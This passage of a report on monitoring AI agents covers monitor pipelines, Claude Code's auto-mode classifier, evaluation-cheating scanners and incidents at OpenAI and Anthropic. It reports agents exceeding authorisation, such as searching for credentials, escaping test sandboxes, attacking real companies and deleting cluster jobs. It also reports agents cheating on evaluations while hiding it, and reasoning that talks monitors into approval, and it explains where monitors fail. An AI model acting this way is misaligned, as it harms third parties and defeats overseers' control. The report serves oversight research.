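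| Test and measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identified the missing requirements | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.49 → 0.56 |
| SilentSwap: located the changed code | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.56 → 0.68 |
| SilentSwap: understood the change | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: identified the decision | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
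| FeedbackTrace: cited a correct passage | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The graph helps monitors find the right place more than it helps them understand what is there. GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at locating changed code but no better at explaining the changes. Even with the graph, all three monitors failed to cite a correct passage in about 40% of the sessions. FeedbackTrace is easier than real monitoring in one respect, because every session contains a decision worth raising and the monitor is told this in its instructions.

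Longer records remain harder for monitors. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into thirds by length and averaged the scores of three monitors. Without the graph, the monitors cited a correct passage in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest, which had a median of about 86,000 tokens. The graph raised the score for the longest sessions to 53%, recovering less than half of the 25-point drop.

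AgentMonBench scores models and does not measure whether people catch more faults with the graph. For coding sessions, the graph mostly rearranges the record rather than shortening it, so a person who read the whole graph would save little time. Reviewers save time by reading only the decision and passages that the monitor picks out. The researchers also added the graph to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks, and Codex then disclosed problems it had not mentioned before, such as test data leaking into training. These were demonstrations, not a controlled test with reviewers.

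### Whether readers open the record

Links to evidence help only if people follow them, and the studies of whether they do are small. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a web agent that displayed its steps, screenshots and a final answer. Four concentrated on the final result rather than the record of steps, and another four investigated only when something in the output looked wrong. One participant noticed that the agent was not using an official website and decided to trust it anyway. When the agent worked out the savings from an aquarium pass, it guessed the youth price in six of 12 attempts, and only half of the participants who received a guessed price noticed.

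In the next experiment, 12 people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's process, a text with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The full record was always on the screen, but participants referred to it only 14 times in about 105 reviews. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognised this in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the list. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference.

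People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable or that there was evidence for each point. The flowchart may have encouraged this, because an agent can follow a sensible process and still misread a price. In a final experiment, 12 people using an improved version of the list found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

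Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, obtained similar results with a tool that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, reapplies the agent's filters and searches, and highlights the evidence. They asked 14 people to check eight answers, half of them wrong. Participants used the tool for four of the answers and ordinary links to the pages for the other four. They could consult the record of the agent's steps throughout.

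| | Ordinary links | Evidence tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct verdict | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Correct verdicts reached without leaving the interface | 2 of 42 | 23 of 46 |

Participants looked at the evidence pages every time they used the tool, so people will open evidence if it is easy enough. But they were much more likely to read no further than those pages. That is usually fine if the tool has selected the right pages, but the tool missed about one in seven of the pages that mattered. Participants were more confident with the tool, but their accuracy did not differ significantly, so most of the added confidence was unjustified.

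Participants in this experiment knew that a researcher was watching and that they had to submit the correct answer. Some of the AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed summaries, or looked at what an agent had done only when the result didn't work. None of these studies measured how often people at work open the record behind a summary that looks complete. The complacency research suggests they will do so less and less if the summaries are usually right.

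A company can avoid depending on this habit by measuring what its summaries lose. Suppose it runs its summarising model on the 50 transcripts with planted faults from the earlier test, and 30 of the summaries mention the fault. The model's summaries would then mention an estimated 60% of such faults, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Reading the 50 summaries takes less than an hour, compared with 50 hours for the transcripts, so the company can repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

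## AI reviewers, with people checking what they flag

A person can read about 380 transcript summaries a day, so a company whose agents produce 40,000 transcripts a day would need more than a hundred people to read summaries of them all. It could instead have a monitor read every transcript and send people only the ones it flags. The amount people read would then depend on how much the monitor flags, rather than on how much the agents write.

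Most monitors work in stages, and a person can catch a fault only if every earlier stage has passed it on:

chance of catching a fault = coverage × filter's hit rate × slower model's hit rate × person's hit rate

If the monitor covers everything and the three hit rates are 95%, 90% and 70%, the company catches 60% of faults.

### From a cheap filter to a human decision

The filter is a cheap model or a simple program that examines every record. It should flag too much rather than too little, because nobody will check the records it doesn't flag. A slower, more expensive model re-examines the flagged records, dismisses most of the false alarms, and sends the remaining records to a person, who decides whether there is a fault and what to do about it. The company then uses those decisions to correct the monitor.

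The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, built a pipeline like this to find agents that cheated in its tests, for example by looking up answers online. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes starting with "overzealous" AI reviewers, which might flag every internet search. People then read the flagged transcripts and tightened the rules. They stored their verdicts so they could test later versions of the reviewers on the same cases.

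CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a version in which three models each read the transcript, along with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can go straight to them. CAISI counts a case as detected if the average confidence is at least 5.

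Many of the corrections addressed missing information rather than poor judgement. The AI reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating until CAISI gave them the intended solution. When two reviewers disagreed, it was often because a rule was unclear. Giving the agents under test clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

### Claude Code's auto mode

CAISI can take its time because it reads transcripts after its agents have finished, but Claude Code's auto mode has to judge an action before it takes effect. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to asking the user. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

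Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can only read or search, as well as edits to project files, which the user can inspect and undo later. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and changes to files outside the project. A fast filter first decides whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

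Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere. An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one example, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
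|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly clears some actions that the filter had caught. If ten of every 10,000 actions are overeager, the slower check prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through about one more of those ten. The share of blocks that are justified rises from about one in 90 to one in six.

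Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. A wrongful block does little harm here, because Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, while a missed action might delete a production database. Anthropic could have kept the filter's lower miss rate, but users who face a wrongful block every dozen actions may well turn the whole system off.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

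In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

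### Why the classifier does not read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes to run. Claude Code removes everything the agent wrote about those commands. An agent that had mistakenly concluded it should delete a folder might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, and the classifier might accept that claim. Claude Code also removes everything the agent's tools returned, because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. A different program scans tool results before the agent reads them.

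When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, it got worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read. When the classifier saw only the commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Under the chosen design, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

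Delegation creates a similar gap. When an agent gives part of its work to a subagent, the agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so anything the agent asks for looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the agent delegates the task, and again on the subagent's actions before it returns its results.

### How often a person has to decide

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops instead. A person therefore mostly sees sessions in which something has gone wrong repeatedly.

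OpenAI's comparable system better shows how much work this saves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions by the coding agent Codex. Codex performed 9,280 inside a sandbox without needing approval. A separate model reviewed the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

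Without the AI reviewer, people would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. A company could therefore give its agents about 200 times as much work before people had to answer as many requests as they would without the reviewer. But if the reviewer still catches the same share of dangerous actions, the number it misses would also grow about 200-fold. In OpenAI's tests, it denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions.

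### Were people any better?

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every permission request. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully people read them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The researchers then ran auto mode on the same commands.

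| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Even early in a session, the testers caught a smaller share than the 20% Turan's simulated reviewer caught at its most exhausted.

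The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers whose files are at stake. However, Anthropic also reports that real users now approve 97% of permission requests. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless requests, their d′ was about 0.8, which would mean they were paying some attention, but not much.

The same article also gives weaker evidence from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

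The table also points to a problem with any pipeline that gives a person the last word. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If they had been able to overrule each block and had judged as they did in the test, the combined hit rate would have been 13%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A warning would surely make people look harder, but it might not restore all of the lost 76 percentage points. Adding a person helps more reliably if either the monitor or the person can stop an action. Even then, the six extra commands that testers caught would raise the hit rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

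### Testing the monitor on labelled cases

To measure a monitor's hit rate, a company needs records whose faults it already knows. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines how to measure the hit rate with a free tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs. The tool runs "scanners", which are programs or AI models that look for one kind of behaviour in many transcripts. People label some of the transcripts, and the tool compares their labels with the scanner's.

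*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, gives an example in which agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of security challenges. The researchers suspected that some agents were refusing to try. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so they wrote a scanner that used a language model to sort transcripts into four categories. On 400 samples, the scanner's category matched the human labeller's 99% of the time.

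Even so, reading the results revealed agents that had given up while claiming the challenge was impossible. The definition of a refusal hadn't covered these cases, so the researchers widened it. The 99% had measured only how well the scanner applied the original definition.

One researcher labelled those cases alone, which is reasonable when the answer is fairly obvious. Whether an action was overeager is more a matter of opinion, and *Seven simple steps* recommends several labellers for such questions. The simplest measure of whether they agree is the share of records on which they give the same answer, but this is misleading when faults are rare. Two people who each flag 5% of records at random will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

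κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two researchers who judged pairs of the companion agent Lita's notes gave the same answer for 58% of the pairs. Chance alone would produce about 57%, so their κ was only 0.02. Agreement was much higher in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025), where one author checked an AI judge's ratings of 50 pieces of reasoning. The κ was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on where Howe and Carroll divided the rating scale.

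If people can't agree on what counts as a fault, a monitor's measured hit rate means little, because the rate depends on whose labels the company uses. The company should first settle the disagreements by clarifying the definition. Labellers also shouldn't know what the monitor decided, because they may copy its decision.

### Planted faults and unflagged records

Serious faults are often too rare for a company to collect enough real ones, so it has to plant some. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that auto mode had missed, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the coding environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

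Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets of attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more convincing, since it is easier to improve a monitor's score on cases its developers have studied.

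Planted faults can still make a monitor look better than it is. The original auto mode missed 5.7% of artificial data leaks but 17% of real overeager actions. These are different kinds of fault, but a company that had tested its classifier only on the data leaks would have been far too confident in it.

Tests should also follow a planted fault through the whole pipeline. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how often those transcripts reach a person. In auto mode's own test, the fast filter caught about 93% of the overeager actions and the full pipeline caught 83%, so anyone who knew only the filter's figure would have overestimated the pipeline.

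Finally, a person has to read a sample of the records the monitor did not flag, because none of the other checks can reveal a kind of fault nobody thought to label or plant.

AISI used a monitor to search its own tests for cheating, and revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It used cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI presents the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. People also review transcripts before AISI publishes any results on what a model can do.

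### Errors that agent and monitor share

If an agent makes a mistake because of a false belief, a monitor built on the same model may share that belief. This worry is realistic because Auto mode uses one Claude model to check another, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer as parts of the same Codex model.

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. Anthropic's experiment found something in between for a person and a model. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. The errors probably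 overlap because some commands look harmless to both people and the model.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested whether nine language models could tell when an assistant had given a customer someone else's personal information. In the easiest version, a leaked detail was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak. The language models averaged 60.9% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, and none scored above about 70%.

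They improved from 58.9% to 83.8% when Xu told them to check whether the detail was of the right kind. So most of the models could make this check but didn't do so without being told. The newest models may do better, since Xu tested only models ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. But a company that had combined all nine would have gained much less than it expected, and considerably less than it would have by adding the 20-line program.

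Xu also had two leading models check an earlier version of the experiment, and both approved all 40 scenarios. A simple statistical test then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have scored well by relying on this pattern. Correcting the flaw invalidated three of Xu's findings.

Some faults aren't visible in a single transcript. If the assistant gives out a plausible address, nothing in the conversation shows whose it is, so reading more carefully would not help a person or a model. When asked to imagine a second run with different data for the other customer, the models still scored 50.4%. When Xu actually ran the request again and told them how to compare the answers, they scored 90%.

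*Seven simple steps* recommends running different kinds of checks in parallel, such as language models, keyword searches and fixed rules, and having people review the cases where the checks disagree. How a company combines the results also affects which cases count. CAISI averages its reviewers' confidence scores, which limits the effect of an occasional false alarm from one of them. But if one of three models reports full confidence and the other two find nothing, the average is only about 3 and the case doesn't count.

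### Long records

AI monitors can read long transcripts far faster than people, but they miss more as transcripts get longer. *Classifier context rot* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on transcripts in which an agent did something dangerous, such as disabling a firewall. When 800,000 tokens of harmless work came before the dangerous action, the models missed it 2 to 30 times as often. Earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens, but coding transcripts often exceed 500,000, which would take a person more than four working days to read.

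Letting the monitor reason for longer usually helped. Running it several times during a session usually helped too, because a check then came soon after each dangerous action. Reminders throughout the transcript helped with obvious faults but not with subtle ones. Training a model specifically for the task had disappointing results.

*Paranoid Monitors* found that monitors can fail on much shorter transcripts. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens from a simulated bank transfer task, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones. A company that sent people the most suspicious runs would have caught fewer malicious ones than by choosing at random. The two studies used different tasks and monitors, so there is no single safe length, but both imply that a hit rate measured on short transcripts shouldn't be applied to long ones.

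Auto mode partly avoids the problem by judging one action at a time from a shortened transcript. This may be why its hit rate held steady in the experiment with testers, though sessions of about 50 requests are probably much shorter than 800,000 tokens.

### Persuasive reasoning

Howe and Carroll's experiments support Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's prose. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, toward behaviors such as preferring a delayed reward to an immediate one. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model followed the principles less and wrote more elaborate justifications for ignoring them. One justification was that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

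A second copy of the original model acted as the monitor. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged a violation when it read only the final answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this error in at most two of about 60 cases.

A larger monitor therefore helps, but companies often use small ones to save time and money. Escalating flagged records to a larger model doesn't solve this, because the reasoning can cause the small monitor to clear a record it should have flagged. All of these models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

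Ignoring the reasoning also has a drawback, because the reasoning sometimes reveals a fault that the actions don't. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, and when asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, which seems right as long as neither monitor can dismiss what the other flags.

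Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on a reviewer like theirs to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, which requires other kinds of monitoring.

### Deferring to the monitor

A person who checks a monitor's flags can defer to it by confirming a flag without looking closely. They can also assume that an unflagged record is fine, which is more serious and harder to notice. The earlier research on automation bias gives good reason to expect both, but few studies have measured them directly in people who review agents' transcripts.

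Lawyers have the same problem when they check documents that software has set aside as irrelevant. Reviewers who know that the software has already rejected every document in front of them tend to reject it again. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, lists this among the reasons such checks go wrong. A company reviewing AI transcripts can avoid it by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has decided. This takes longer because the reviewer also loses the monitor's pointers to the relevant passages, so it makes more sense for a sample than for every flag.

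### Breast screening with AI triage

Doctors have tested machine triage far more rigorously than AI developers have. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. The AI assigned each woman's images to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. The rise in detections doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists missed, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

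Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (about 93). Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detections didn't bring more false alarms.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. This is too strong, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it did show that.

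A radiologist still looked at every woman's images, so the AI could not have saved more than half of the reading. The trial is good evidence for using AI to decide where a second reader is needed, but it provides little support for a pipeline in which nobody reads the unflagged records. Growth at the rate OpenAI has seen would also cancel out a 44% saving in a few months.

### Legal review

Lawyers have gone further and use software to decide which documents not to read. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. In technology-assisted review, a lawyer labels some documents, and a program uses the labels to predict which others are relevant. In continuous active learning, a common version, people keep reading the documents that the program ranks highest, and each decision improves the ranking. They stop when few relevant documents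 are turning up, and leave the rest unread.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the best-known test of this approach. Two such methods did at least as well as exhaustive human review, with only a tiny fraction of the effort. Review of agents' records needs a similar saving.

The human standard was not very high, though. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) cites earlier research that put the practical limit for any method at about 65% recall and 65% precision, because that is how well people agree with one another. Whether a document is relevant is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a patient has cancer.

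Lawyers also often lack a trustworthy measure of what the software missed. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) that estimates of recall are valid only if they rest on independent judgements, a condition litigation rarely meets. In a case about the collapse of an insurance company, they had reviewers assess documents without knowing the earlier verdicts. According to Grossman's *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, no organisation certified the software or the methods for checking it as of January 2021.

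Courts have nevertheless accepted technology-assisted review, partly because they compare it with other review methods. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, reproduces a 2012 opinion in which a New York judge wrote that a review method should find more relevant documents, with fewer irrelevant ones, than another method would, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. By that standard, missing 17% of overeager actions could be acceptable if users would otherwise approve nearly everything.

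### What AI oversight often lacks

A cancer missed in breast screening usually becomes apparent within a few years, whoever overlooked it, but an agent's fault may never come to light. If a monitor misses an agent weakening a security setting and nobody exploits the change, the transcript will stay labelled harmless, and the monitor will appear to catch a larger share of faults than it does.

Both fields also compared the machine with what people would have done without it. MASAI had a randomly chosen control group, and the legal experiments had an exhaustive human review. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people is a rare equivalent for AI agents, but it covered only clearly dangerous commands, one at a time. No such comparison exists for subtle faults in transcripts that take days to read, because paying people to read enough of them carefully would be extremely expensive.

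Radiologists and lawyers could also define their targets in advance, and those targets stayed much the same during the test. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. Developers replace their agents, and often the monitors too, every few months, so a company that spent even a year on such a test would be measuring a monitor it no longer used. *Seven simple steps* recommends validating a scanner again whenever the model behind it changes.

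## How OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their own agents' records

No developer can wait years for a trial like MASAI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how they monitor their own agents, along with accounts of what went wrong. At both companies, AI models examine millions of transcripts and people read very few of them. In some of the failures, neither an AI monitor nor a person had examined the record. In others, people had the evidence but overlooked or misjudged it, or an AI monitor wrongly cleared the record.

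### Tens of millions of transcripts at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described five months of monitoring the coding agents that its staff use. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor examined tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, which OpenAI passed to its safety oversight and security response teams. Many of these conversations were tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

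OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that more serious cases reached a person within 30 minutes. The agents sometimes too readily tried to get around restrictions that blocked a task, but OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage.

If there were 20 million transcripts, people had to look at one in 20,000. A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, so two full-time reviewers could spend an hour on each. OpenAI had therefore kept human review manageable for this kind of work, but the review's effectiveness depends on what the monitor missed.

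OpenAI compared the monitor's flags with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as some that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches more than employees who come across faults while working. It is weaker evidence of the monitor's hit rate, because employees tend to report what is easy to notice, and a fault that both missed would not appear in the comparison. The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported ten faults, a monitor with a hit rate of only 74% would still have had a 5% chance of flagging all ten.

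To test their monitors more directly, both OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, according to GovAI, with the usual limits of planted faults.

### Anthropic's uneven coverage

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a similar arrangement, in which the monitors' coverage is much less even. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page report, lists the share of each kind of internal traffic that the monitors examine.

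| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | Output only | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a large effect, from common coding harnesses | Output and the prompt before it | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Output and the prompt before it | 0.2% |
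| All other traffic | Output and the prompt before it | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads prompts also examines everything the output-only monitor flags. This is a form of risk-weighted sampling. A potentially damaging action in a common coding harness is 125 times as likely to reach the prompt-reading monitor as a tool call elsewhere. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had put its cybersecurity evaluations, which later produced its worst incidents, in the group sampled at 0.2%.

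A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest so that researchers can pick out the most worrying cases. They read about 50 transcripts a week, close to OpenAI's 46 alerts. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it discarded most of the real faults.

Some filtering is unavoidable. If all 50 transcripts were false alarms that had survived the filter, people would have had to check about 9,250 a week without it. At ten minutes each, that would take about 50 full-time reviewers. thezvi thinks losing some real faults is tolerable if the filter discards them more or less at random, but not if it always discards the same kind.

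### Agents and conversations that no monitor covered

The Risk Report also describes agents that the monitoring did not cover. An employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster, and people discovered the agents because they noticed the missing jobs.

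Anthropic thinks the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. If the subagent had copied a file instead, the action might not have alerted anyone.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats a different gap as the Risk Report's most serious disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations that contractors had with Anthropic's models to provide feedback for training. These conversations involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of what the classifiers would have flagged.

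Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations it had kept. People then checked the 62 flagged conversations that were not deliberate tests and found no worrying misuse. These were conversations rather than agent runs, but the same thing could happen to a monitor of agents. A reviewer who receives no flags can't tell whether there are no faults or the monitor has stopped running.

Another commentary on the Risk Report, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends regularly feeding known violations into a filter and treating any that get through as proof that it is broken. Running this test daily would probably have exposed the contractor gap within a day or two.

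### Three intrusions, then a fourth

The worst of Anthropic's coverage failures involved cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. Developers often run these tests without the usual safeguards to find out what the model can do.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents.

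In each of them, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's later assessment describes what followed. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised the systems were real.

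Each of these runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. At the 0.2% rate, any one record had a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew of it. Anthropic did not start looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement.

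The UK's AISI had a much easier search when its own tests went wrong. It ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, deliberately allowing internet access, and in ten of the runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets. AISI reported this on 4 August, a week after the last run. Those ten runs were 8% of the 122, whereas Anthropic was looking for six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

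Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. The company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search the records, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates this incident to January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

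A monitor that caught every incident in the transcripts it read would still have missed the fourth incident if it had read only the transcripts in the first search. The figure of 141,006 reviewed runs doesn't show how many relevant runs were missing from the list.

### The scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that runs its most dangerous tests, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and subagent logs. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those.

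The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. People could not have done this work, since reading even the 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken about 1,100 people a year.

The result is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a scan. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic designed this one after seeing those four. Also, if an agent sabotaged its work without using the internet, the first stage would probably not have passed its transcript to Claude, so the scan would have missed it.

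A separate review of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations of unreleased models found no case in which a model had broken out of a test environment to reach outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system.

### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was different, because staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

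The monitoring tool worked here, and the responders found out what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. Nobody had escalated the May observation as significant, so the people who made the decision in June may not have known about it. The FBI had the same problem with the Fort Hood messages, where different people held different parts of the pattern.

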